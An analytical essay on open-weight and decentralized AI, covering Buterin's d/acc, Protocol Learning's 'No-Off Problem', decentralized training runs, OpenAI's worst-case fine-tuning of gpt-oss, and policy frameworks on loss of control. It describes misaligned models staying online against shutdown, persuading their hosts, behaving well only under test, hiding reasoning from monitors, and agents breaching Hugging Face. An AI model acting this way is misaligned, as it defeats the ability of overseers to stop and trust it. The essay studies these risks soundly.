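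Open weights limit what any one AI company can charge or forbid. They do less to limit the companies that own the data centres, especially if those companies act together or a government gives them all the same order. Someone who has a model's weights but rents the computers to run it can switch providers as long as another one is willing to rent to them.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has probably done the most to combine support for dispersal with concern about disempowerment. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air testers that detect a new virus and vaccine designs that any modern hospital could use.

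Buterin thinks the two aims support each other. If attack is easy, people live in constant danger and may accept a strongman who promises to protect them. Easy defence removes the need for a protector. He also thinks central authorities are often dangerous themselves. In his view, militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, yet governments would probably exempt them from any safety rules. This is a serious problem for plans that leave strong AI to a trusted few.

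But Buterin also criticises people who promote decentralised AI and neglect defence. He says their approach might prevent a human dictatorship but doesn't adequately address the risk of humans as a whole losing power to AI. An argument for open release that cites him is incomplete without this criticism.

He proposes building AI as a tool that responds to its user, rather than as an agent that acts alone, and eventually joining people and machines through brain-computer interfaces. To encourage this, he would make users liable for harm their AI causes. He also suggests making the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over, for instance by hacking, liable, to give them a reason to secure it. This would help against power-seeking AI, which needs computers and money to grow. The effect of liability on gradual disempowerment is less certain, because if an agent working alone is faster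 and cheaper than a person with a tool, competition will favour the agent unless the damages are large enough to change that.

If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them from running unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off only some countries' chips.

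Under this plan, even a committed decentraliser accepts a common off switch for the most powerful machines, though home computers would be exempt. The switch would be hard to use against a particular rival, but any of the three bodies could still threaten to withhold its signature from everyone.

### A million loyal AIs

Suppose a country has a million households, and each owns an AI system that is better than its owners at every job. Each system does what its household wants and never deceives anyone in it. Nobody has a monopoly and no system is misaligned, so this is about the best that spreading AI widely could achieve. Who would hold power after twenty years?

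Almost nobody could live on wages, so households would depend on what their AI systems earned. If everyone had the same model, nobody could charge much for its work, because a neighbour could offer the same work for less. Most of the income would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as chips, electricity and land. If households rented their computers, data centre owners would get most of the money and probably most of the power.

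Suppose each household starts with an equal share of the machines. Most households spend some of their earnings and insist on understanding what their AI is doing, and their wealth doubles every five years. The other 1% reinvest everything and approve whatever their AI proposes, so their wealth doubles every two years. After twenty years, most households are 16 times as rich as before, but the 1% are 1,024 times as rich and own 39% of everything. Five years later, they own 65%.

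These growth rates are invented, and taxes could narrow the gap. But if households that supervise their AI less grow faster, an equal start and perfect loyalty aren't enough to keep power equal. Sharma and colleagues have a related worry that, before AI works alone, teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working unaided, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

The other 99% would still be rich, but they might find it hard to steer the country. Imagine that each AI could earn its household $100 in a way that does $1,000 of damage to the environment, spread evenly over the million households. Each household would bear only a tenth of a cent of the damage its own AI caused, so a loyal AI that considered only its household's interests would go ahead. If every AI did this, each household would gain $100 and lose $1,000. This would happen even though every AI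 was loyal, and no household could solve the problem by giving its own AI different orders.

The households would need a law that bound all of them, and therefore a government that responded to them. Owning the machines would help, because the state would depend on those machines for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues fear a state that no longer needs its people. The households could threaten to switch their machines off, which people living on a state income couldn't do. A million households could also use their AI systems to help negotiate an agreement.

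Owners are easier to replace than workers, though. A government that jails a striking nurse gets no nursing done, but one that confiscates a machine can put it to work. The households would be safe only as long as the police refused to take the machines or the households could defend them. Children who had grown up during the twenty years couldn't earn a living by working, and would own only what their parents or the state had given them.

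After twenty years, power would probably lie with a minority of households that owned most of the machines, unless the others had voted early on to tax and share the wealth. Power would then be concentrated, but humanity as a whole would be disempowered only if even the richest owners could no longer get their AI systems to stop when told to, which could not happen if the systems were perfectly loyal. With real AI systems, however, the households that checked them least would have grown fastest, so the most powerful systems would belong to the people least likely to notice that something was wrong.

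## Networks that nobody can switch off

Protocol Learning, a scheme Long proposed in 2024, would spread a single model across many owners, none of whom would have a complete copy. Long thinks such networks would make advanced AI safer overall, but he also describes a danger he calls the "No-Off Problem", in which nobody could shut down a model that turned out to be harmful.

### How Protocol Learning would work

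Training a leading model costs too much for volunteers, and a company that gives its weights away has trouble earning the cost back, so Long expects free releases of leading models to stop. The Protocol Learning proposal would pay people in shares of the finished model for contributing computing power.

The network divides the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and gives each participant's machine one of them. Text enters at the first stage, and each machine runs its stage and passes the result on. After the last stage, corrections travel back along the same route, and each machine adjusts its own weights. Each stage has copies on several machines, as in Pluralis's Agora system.

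Participants earn credentials in proportion to the work they do. Credentials give their holders access to the model, and holders can sell them to people who took no part in the training. The participants' machines keep running the model together.

These shares are worth something only if nobody can get the model without them. A participant with a full copy could undercut the network by running the model more cheaply in one data centre. An attacker might try to build up a full copy by leaving and rejoining until they had held every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which neighbouring stages regularly make random changes that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies by 3 and the next by 4, which makes 12. If the network doubles the first and halves the second, they multiply by 6 and 2, which still makes 12. But an attacker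 who combines the old first stage with the new second one gets 3 × 2 = 6 instead of 12. Real stages contain large grids of numbers, which the network multiplies by a random grid on one side and by its inverse on the other.

When Long and colleagues put mismatched stages together, repairing the model took at least 60% of the computation needed to train it from scratch. They tested this on a model with about a billion parameters, simulated on one machine, so it isn't clear how well the defence would work on a real network.

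### Why owners might not switch it off

A few people can stop a model in a data centre by ordering the power cut, but a model on Long's network would keep running after some machines were switched off, as long as the rest together held every stage of the model.

Suppose 10,000 machines hold a model split into 16 stages, with 625 copies of each stage. If every owner independently had a 99% chance of leaving, only about 100 machines would remain, but there would still be a 97% chance that at least one copy of every stage survived. The model would run slowly until new participants joined. To be sure of stopping it, someone would have to remove every copy of at least one stage. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis's system can guard against that by sending newcomers to whichever stage is short of machines.

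The owners also have a reason to stay. An owner who leaves loses income and hardly weakens the network. The remaining owners may even earn more, because they share the same customers among fewer machines, and a newcomer can profit by taking the empty place. Most owners could agree that the model was dangerous while each waited for the others to leave.

A persuasive model would make such a network even harder to shut down. Long points out that a model doesn't need self-awareness or agency to influence people. It might convince the machines' owners that the warnings were exaggerated, or attract new owners. The fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument, that power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity, becomes somewhat more plausible, because a misaligned system on such a network would already have thousands of machines and many people with a financial interest in keeping it on. It wouldn't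 have to steal money or copy itself in secret.

### Better checks and fewer brakes

An open network has to check that participants do the work it pays them for, since someone could send back random numbers and collect the reward. Ideally, every result would come with a short proof that the calculation was right. Long says no effective method exists for leading models, partly because rounding makes the same calculation come out slightly differently each time. The alternative is to have participants put down a deposit. The network repeats a sample of the calculations, and anyone caught cheating loses the deposit.

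A deposit makes cheating unprofitable, but it doesn't stop someone who is willing to lose money. Long thinks a government might use this to stop a training run it considered dangerous, by repeatedly joining and submitting bad results until it ruined the model. In a made-up example, if the deposit were $200 and the network checked 5% of results, each bad result would cost the government $10 on average, and a million would cost $10 million. If checking took so little computation that the network could check every result, it would reject all million, however much the government spent. Long thinks physical measures, such as disrupting communications, might then be the only way to stop the model.

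The better a network gets at keeping out participants who cheat, the harder it is for outsiders to halt it through sabotage. Sabotage has limits even when the network's checks are imperfect. During training, the network could return to a copy of the model saved before the sabotage. Once training is finished, bad training results can't harm the model, so a government would have to corrupt the model's answers instead. Developers also have every reason to block sabotage, because they can't tell a government preventing a disaster from a competitor ruining a rival.

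Networks that nobody can switch off have begun to appear. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work. A validator scored contributions by whether they improved the model, and the system scaled each contribution so that no single participant could dominate an update.

### Would such networks reduce the overall risk?

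Long concludes that leading models would pose less risk under Protocol Learning than if they were left to companies. Most of his reasons concern dangers other than a model that nobody can stop.

| Reason | Danger it addresses | Effect on the risk from a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Many owners, so a few companies don't decide what every AI tutor teaches | Power concentration | None |
| People in smaller countries can own part of a leading model | Power concentration, rivalry between states | Little |
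| Developers who pool their computers have less need to race | Careless development | Could make misalignment less likely |
| Training data and methods are public | Hidden flaws and sabotage | Could reveal some problems early |
| Nobody can take the weights and strip the safeguards | Misuse | Keeps individuals from altering the model |

The argument about racing is the most relevant, because developers with more time might avoid building a misaligned model at all. But it assumes that people will join forces once they see that one large network beats any company. Several networks could compete instead, and owners paid according to performance would want theirs to win. Bittensor's co-founder seemed to be racing when he promised to outdo the developer of Covenant-72B, which had left the network in April 2026. "We are going to train 1 Trillion [parameters]," he wrote, according to TAO Daily.

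Public training data would help outsiders look for sabotage, but wouldn't necessarily reveal what goal a model had learned. The researchers whose agent went to the coin's old position, for example, knew exactly how they had trained it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling a model's weights, and that it could help someone host harmful AI without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and publish measurements, but this would work poorly on a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

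The last reason in the table does give networks an advantage over open weights, where thousands of operators each decide how careful to be. On a network, the owners would have to agree to a change. But Long is comparing networks with companies, and a company that hosts its own model can prevent tampering too.

None of these reasons gives anyone a way to stop a misaligned model, so Long's conclusion depends on how the risks compare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a leading model is dangerously misaligned, and that a company would stop it half the time but a network only a tenth of the time. Moving the model to a network then raises the risk of an unstopped misaligned model by 2 percentage points (5% × 40%). The network could still be safer overall if it reduced the risk of a lasting human dictatorship by more than 2 points. Someone who fears dictatorship much more than misalignment might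 reasonably accept that trade-off. But Long doesn't estimate either risk, and he calls the No-Off Problem the most significant long-term risk of his proposal.

He also has a commercial interest in the answer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists his company, Pluralis, as having raised $7.6 million. To his credit, he still described the problem plainly.

### How large the networks are

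In 2024 Long argued that a network could gather far more computing power than any company if it paid people to contribute. His precedent was Bitcoin, which pays people to do calculations that secure the currency. Bitcoin used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. The 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts, so Bitcoin used about 70 times as much power.

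The comparison now looks much less impressive, because companies are building AI data centres of about a gigawatt each, which cuts the ratio to 17. Electricity is also a poor measure, because AI equipment costs far more per watt than Bitcoin equipment. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) values all of Bitcoin's infrastructure at about $30 billion, roughly the price of one gigawatt-scale AI site. That would have been enough to train a leading model in 2025, so the precedent shows that payment can attract equipment on a serious scale, but not that a network would have far more of it than the companies.

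Epoch AI found that the largest completed training runs on decentralised networks had used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models such as Grok 4. The computation used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for leading models, so the networks would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade, partly because they may struggle to find enough computers. Slow connections also make training less efficient, and training across 10,000 separate machines might take six times as much computation for the same result.

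The table compares five runs from 2025 and 2026. It measures text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates computation with a common rule that multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, then by six.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Computation, as a share of Covenant-72B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B, September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 0.3% |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1,100 billion | 100% |
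| Pluralis-8B, May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 5% |
| Orion-100B, mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 1% |

By this rule, training Covenant-72B took about a thirteenth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, and less than a hundredth of its estimate for GPT-5. It scored 67.1% on a broad knowledge test, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. That puts it years behind the frontier, while the best open-weight models are months behind.

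Covenant-72B also differed from Protocol Learning, because every participant held the whole model and the developer, Covenant AI, published the weights. Fortune (2025) explains that a network of this kind can't train a model too big for its participants' machines. Long wants to avoid that limit by splitting the model up. At most 20 participants contributed to any one update of Covenant-72B, and each had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost of such a set-up at about $50 an hour, which keeps most people out.

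Cruz's own project did split a model across 48 older chips, which cost as little as $1.25 an hour each. But the chips were in five American data centres, and strangers couldn't join the run. The team stopped it after about two days because of the cost, which shows that an organisation can still switch off a network if it pays all the bills.

Pluralis's runs come closest to Long's design. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that more than 1,700 consumer chips took part in Node0-7.5B, with only a weak check on whether participants were running the right software. For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues state that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". At one point Pluralis's public dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power. Its machines also averaged the weights of each stage's copies and saved the stages to cloud storage,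 so the company could presumably have halted the run or assembled the whole model. Pluralis is gradually removing these central parts. Pluralis Research reports that machines in the September run passed work directly to one another instead of through centralised trainers.

The No-Off Problem could arrive before networks can train leading models, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one. A network could take a company's open-weight model and run pieces of it on different computers. Long mentions Petals, a volunteer system that has run a 70-billion-parameter model at up to six tokens a second. At that speed, an agent writing a million tokens in sequence would take almost two days. This is too slow to compete with a company's agents, but fast enough to keep a model running after its developer wanted it shut down.

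### What governments can still reach

Nobody can recall open weights, but governments may still be able to interfere with their use. Kryś and colleagues argue that running an open model on a large scale still takes specialised chips, which are typically in data centres and cost more than most people can afford. A government can find a data centre and order it to drop a customer. A true peer-to-peer network, where machines coordinate directly without a central server, might have no obvious place to intervene. A model running on such a network could be harder to stop than an open-weight one, even though fewer people could alter it.

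Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised training system in July 2025, and the runs in the table haven't produced one. The more powerful networks still depend on data-centre hardware. Even Psyche, a network coordinated by a blockchain, has nodes "spread out through data centers", according to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*. A government could approach the owners of those buildings if it could identify them and other countries cooperated. A network of home computers would be harder to reach, but such networks have so far been much weaker.

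A network that splits its model also has a weakness that separate copies of an open model don't, because its machines must stay in constant contact. Avraham and colleagues required 200 megabits per second for Pluralis-8B, and an internet provider might notice and block traffic like that. A network in which every machine has the whole model would be harder to spot. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

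### Ways to restore a stop

Designers could let the owners vote to shut a model down, with software on each machine that deletes its stage of the model if the vote passes. But the network pays these owners to keep the model running. If votes were proportional to shares, the biggest contributors would decide, and anyone who wanted the model to survive could buy more shares. The model itself might influence the campaign. A low threshold would make a shutdown easier, but it would also let a few competitors destroy a useful model. Owners could ignore the result by removing the software that enforces it. In the earlier example, if a random 1% of owners did this, they would probably still have every stage between them.

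The advantage of expiring credentials is that the network stops unless somebody keeps renewing them. Pluralis's system already has the necessary parts. A central service, the Authorizer, gives each machine a short-lived credential, and honest machines refuse to connect to any machine without one. Avraham and colleagues note that the operator can expel a machine by declining to renew its credential. The operator could presumably stop a whole run by renewing none of them.

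But somebody has to hold the key that signs the credentials. That person or company becomes a gatekeeper whom a government could pressure, a thief could rob or a persuasive model could deceive. Several bodies could share the job. If five of nine had to sign every week, it would take five refusals to stop the network. The machines' owners could still install software that ignored the expiry date or trusted a different key. The Authorizer can check a machine's software when it joins, but can't stop owners who agree to run the network without it. Buterin's plan for weekly approvals would build the requirement into the chips, which are much harder to alter than software, but it would exempt home computers.

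Stopping the payments would remove the owners' main reason to stay, but Bittensor's own members disagree about whether anyone can stop them. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that when Covenant AI left in April, it accused the co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping authority over the network. Covenant AI also said that Steeves had suspended payments to its part of the network. Steeves replied that he cannot suspend them, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). If Covenant AI was right, one man had the power to stop those payments. The work continued after the main developer left, and Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes a 10-billion-parameter model that participants in the same part of Bittensor trained between June and August.

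A shutdown would also have to last, since owners could later switch their machines back on. In principle, the method that protects the weights from theft could make a shutdown permanent. Each machine would randomly change its stage of the model without telling its neighbours, then delete its record of the change. The stages would no longer fit together, and repairing them might cost more than half as much as training a new model. This would fail if anyone had kept a matching set of stages from before the shutdown, and networks need such copies to recover from ordinary breakdowns.

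## How existing arguments for open release deal with disempowerment

Networks like Protocol Learning are still rare, so most published arguments for openness are about open weights. The usual argument is that publishing a model adds little to the dangers that already exist. This answers the concern about disempowerment only if disempowerment is among the dangers compared.

### A test built for misuse

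The danger a release adds is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a test for it, based on the way computer security experts analyse threats. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
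3. Find out what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could improve the defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use open models too. (That was in February 2024, when language models were much worse at hacking.) They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a phone. The test therefore doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found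 that six had left steps incomplete.

The test defines marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, and Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote. That was a reasonable limit for a paper about misuse. They also warned that the test couldn't settle a release decision alone, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't deal with risks nobody has thought of. It would be a mistake to treat a low score for misuse as a sign that the release is safe in general.

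The test doesn't suit a misaligned AI agent well. There is no malicious person to name in the first step. There is very little existing harm to compare with in the second, and there may be no evidence for the fourth until models are capable enough to cause a disaster. Older technology is also a poor baseline. A search engine can already help a terrorist learn about pathogens, so it makes sense to ask what a chatbot adds. But a search engine doesn't pursue aims of its own, so almost all the risk from a misaligned agent is new by comparison. The useful comparison is with a hosted version of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues allow for that comparison, and using it would be one way to adapt the test.

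### How OpenAI tested its open models

OpenAI used a demanding version of this approach before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

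They first rewarded the model for obeying dangerous requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained one copy on biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and another on 264 hacking exercises. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the biology copy beat the company's closed o3 model by a point on one test and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking copy did worse than o3 on every test, and without hints it couldn't complete any of the simulated attacks on a network.

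OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The study covered two of the three dangers that OpenAI tracks. The third, AI that improves itself, is the closest to disempowerment. Wallace and colleagues left it out because gpt-oss was far from the "High" level and a little more training was unlikely to get it there. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company did test the unaltered model on software and AI research tasks, where it performed no better than existing OpenAI models.

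These tests measured what the model could do and how often it refused, but they weren't designed to find out whether it had picked up unintended aims. OpenAI's best defence is that the model was too weak for such aims to matter. In the hacking exercises it often managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach, and an agent like that probably couldn't escape anyone's control for long. This was a good argument about gpt-oss in 2025, but it is much less convincing for models that can finish a day's skilled work.

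OpenAI did take one precaution that could help against misalignment. Its researchers had found that a model penalised for bad thoughts in its written reasoning can learn to hide them and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore didn't train the gpt-oss models' reasoning to look acceptable, and hoped that people running the models would monitor it. But those people may not do so, and anyone can retrain the models.

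METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI adopted nine of its 17 recommendations. OpenAI hadn't asked whether publishing the weights was a good idea, and the review didn't cover a well-funded company that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result. METR's example is a biology start-up, which might make the model more dangerous by accident. OpenAI told METR that it had set its thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but didn't reveal what they were.

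The comparison with other open models is also a problem because rivals' releases can make a model look safer. In outside tests by SecureBio, the altered gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's R1, then the strongest open model available to the testers. Before OpenAI had finished its tests, Chinese companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which were competitive with the altered model in biology. Those releases allowed OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance what open models could do.

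In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this a "moving target" and object that OpenAI judged itself by its own rules. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without publishing comparable tests. Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten releases is 10% more dangerous than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model that preceded all ten. Wallace and colleagues foresaw this and urged developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

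### What technology companies told Washington

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter against restrictions, first appeared with 25 signatories, and a later version has more than 200, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The letter admits that modified models are hard to trace once the weights are public, but argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. This addresses misuse, but the letter doesn't mention misalignment or AI systems escaping human control.

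Two of their arguments are still somewhat relevant to disempowerment. They point out that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and argue that a broad community could find the faults in open ones, which might include unintended aims. They also warn against leaving critical technology to a few providers, but this is mainly an argument about power concentration. It gives no reason to think humans would keep control of AI systems owned by thousands of companies.

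The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is sensible for fraud, because governments can measure it and respond. It works badly for a lasting loss of human power, because people can't safely wait until it has happened. The signatories could answer that a smaller failure is also a demonstrated harm, and that the Hugging Face breach should count. Hugging Face and OpenAI both signed the letter, but it doesn't mention the breach or suggest any protection against a repeat.

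The letter also doesn't address gradual disempowerment. It presents the spread of AI through factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms as a benefit, and promises customers greater control, meaning control over their data and their choice of supplier. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead about whether institutions will still need people once AI does most of the work.

Anthropic's reply, by its chief executive Dario Amodei, deals more directly with misalignment, but Amodei is most afraid that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to this kind of power concentration, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services.

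His second concern groups cyberattacks and biological attacks with the possibility that powerful models have serious alignment problems. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones on these risks, because developers can't easily monitor them, add guardrails or take them back. He also doubts that wide access will necessarily favour defenders, because someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence could take years.

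Amodei proposes stopping sales of powerful chips to China and cracking down on large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's model. He also wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. The tests would show whether open models are more dangerous, so nobody would have to assume they are.

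This is a better response to disempowerment than the letter's, but Amodei's second concern combines misuse and misalignment, and this leads him into a weak argument. He says that stopping American businesses from using open models would do nothing about this concern, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the bad actors. That is a good point about terrorists, but a misaligned model can do harm without a bad actor, and a legitimate business could run one without knowing. There may be other good reasons to oppose such a ban, but this one addresses only misuse.

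Alignment tests also have limits that Amodei doesn't discuss. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, and users can change an open model after it passes. He acknowledges that the tests would have to be global and include China, and he thinks limited cooperation is possible, though his example is preventing biological weapons. Even a test that worked perfectly wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, because well-behaved models can replace people too.

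Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it might gain from rules that open developers find hard to meet. Amodei denies wanting protection from competition, and here he argues against a ban that would probably have helped his company.

### A framework for deciding what to release

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 gives developers much more detailed advice. Tse and colleagues adapted it from a general framework for advanced AI, in which many procedures rely on the developer being able to monitor or withdraw a model. They had to find replacements that would work after the weights were public.

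Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a model on four dimensions. The last column of this table applies each dimension to a misaligned model, which they don't do themselves.

| Dimension | What the developer considers | What open release changes | Effect if the model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where the model runs and who oversees it | Anyone can run it anywhere | Nobody may notice what it is doing |
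| Threat source | Who or what could set off the harm | More people can alter the model | Harmless fine-tuning might give it bad aims |
| Enabling capability | The most anyone could get the model to do | Users can add abilities after release | It might gain the skills to escape control |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover | Defenders get the model too | Recovery might be impossible |

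A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more danger than society can absorb. Developers should therefore be more cautious about releasing a model openly than about hosting it, even if its abilities are the same. The right decision can change over time, for example if hospitals improve their computer security.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should limit access or open it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the developer can't take them back, and everyone else has to limit the damage.

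Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of an alternative to immediate publication. Z.ai chose a staged release because the model's abilities could help attackers as well as defenders. Staged release could also help against misalignment, since the security partners who tested the model first might notice an agent disobeying instructions while Z.ai could still withdraw the model. But security specialists looking for ways to misuse a model may not check whether it has aims of its own, and the protection ends once the weights are public.

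Loss of control is missing from the framework's list of risks, but it comes up elsewhere. Misalignment is a possible threat source in the second dimension. Tse and colleagues also want developers to disclose how they monitor a model's reasoning, in case the model is hiding harmful intentions. Most importantly, a developer would have to suspend the release of a model that crossed one of the general framework's red lines for loss of control.

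### Is missing evidence a good enough reason?

Tse and colleagues justify the omission by saying they see no substantial evidence that open release makes AI systems more likely to escape human control, though they don't deny that this might happen. The best-known incident supports them to some extent, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models, not on open ones. The general framework still covers loss of control, and the red lines still apply. They could add that openness might reduce the risk by letting outsiders find faults, and that companies are more likely to follow the framework if the dangers it lists are well supported. These are good reasons not to treat every open model as a potential catastrophe.

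But missing evidence is informative only if we would expect to have found some by now if the risk were real. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that open release makes loss of control much worse. If it does, and they would have had a 90% chance of seeing good evidence by now, seeing none should lower their estimate to about 9%. If that chance were only 10%, their estimate should barely move, to about 47%.

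Until recently, AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, and open models are still months behind the best closed ones. So we would have seen few serious failures of open models by now even if open release were going to become very dangerous. Dickson's examples of models that misbehaved after fine-tuning are some evidence of how such failures might happen, but not of how often.

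Tse and colleagues also treat misuse differently from disempowerment. They want developers to find out what the most determined attacker could do with the weights, and to allow for worse than the tests show, even if no terrorist has yet used an open model. If developers should prepare for the worst misuse because they can't take a model back, it is hard to see why they should wait for evidence of disempowerment.

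Researchers could gather better evidence without waiting for a disaster. Huang and colleagues think loss of control requires a bad motive, enough ability and a way to evade monitoring. A copy of an open model that nobody monitors needs only the first two. Researchers could score an open model on Huang and colleagues' tests, fine-tune it as an ordinary business would, and score it again. Higher scores after fine-tuning would be evidence that open release adds to the risk. If many such experiments found no change, leaving disempowerment out of the case for open release would be much easier to defend.

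Other documents already treat disempowerment separately, including *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Tse and colleagues cite. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also lists loss of control as one of three kinds of catastrophe, along with cyberattacks and chemical or biological harm.

Adding loss of control later, as promised, would help with future models but not with those already public. The red lines don't fully solve this either, because they come from a framework written largely for developers that keep control of their models, and the new framework was meant to adapt such rules. Because loss of control isn't on the list, developers get little advice on whether ordinary fine-tuning could push a model across the red line for loss of control after release.

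Tse and colleagues have good reason to give this risk less weight than misuse, but not to leave it off the list. Listing it would only require developers to look for the danger while they can still keep the model weights private. It wouldn't forbid a release.

### What European rules require

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes nearly the opposite approach to missing evidence. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists don't yet have enough data to assess fully. Developers must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so they can't drop one because the evidence is thin. The four are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

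The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most advanced models. ASIS, an association for security professionals, quotes the Commission as including "loss of control over the model" among these risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

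According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Act exempts some open-source models from transparency duties, but not those with systemic risk. Tse and colleagues confirm that developers of open models with systemic risk must still evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, report serious incidents and protect them from hackers. A company that changes a model enough can also become legally responsible for it as its provider. This helps if a large company fine-tunes a model carelessly, but officials would struggle to find an anonymous user who did the same.

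Developers who sign the code promise to assess a model's risks fully before they put it on the market. If the risk isn't acceptable, they add safeguards and assess the model again. This timing suits open models because the developer can't reverse an open release. The code also requires monitoring after release, which is much harder when other people run the model.

A more serious gap is in how the Act decides which models count. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10 trillion trillion calculations. Epoch AI estimated that Kimi K2.5 used about 6 trillion trillion, even though it scored close to GPT-5. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but somebody has to notice it first. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter worried instead that hundreds of models would soon be above the threshold and that most wouldn't be among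 the most advanced. In their statement on the chapter, they suggested that the Commission explore thresholds based partly on what a model can do, which could help with both problems.

In the United States, California's Senate Bill 53 also requires developers to deal with threats of loss of control, according to Apollo Research (2025). Such rules concern what a particular model might do, so they would have little effect on gradual disempowerment.

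The table compares how each document treats disempowerment that nobody intends.

| Document | Harms considered | Is disempowerment addressed? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | Seven kinds of intentional misuse | No | Takeover scenarios are "speculative" |
| Wallace and colleagues, 2025 | Biological and cyber misuse | No | Self-improvement was far from "High"; no reason given for leaving out misalignment |
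| *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, July 2026 | Cyberattacks, hidden faults, dependence on a few companies | No | None |
| Anthropic's reply, July 2026 | Authoritarian power, misuse, misalignment | Partly, through mandatory alignment tests | Powerful models may have serious alignment problems, and nobody can withdraw released weights |
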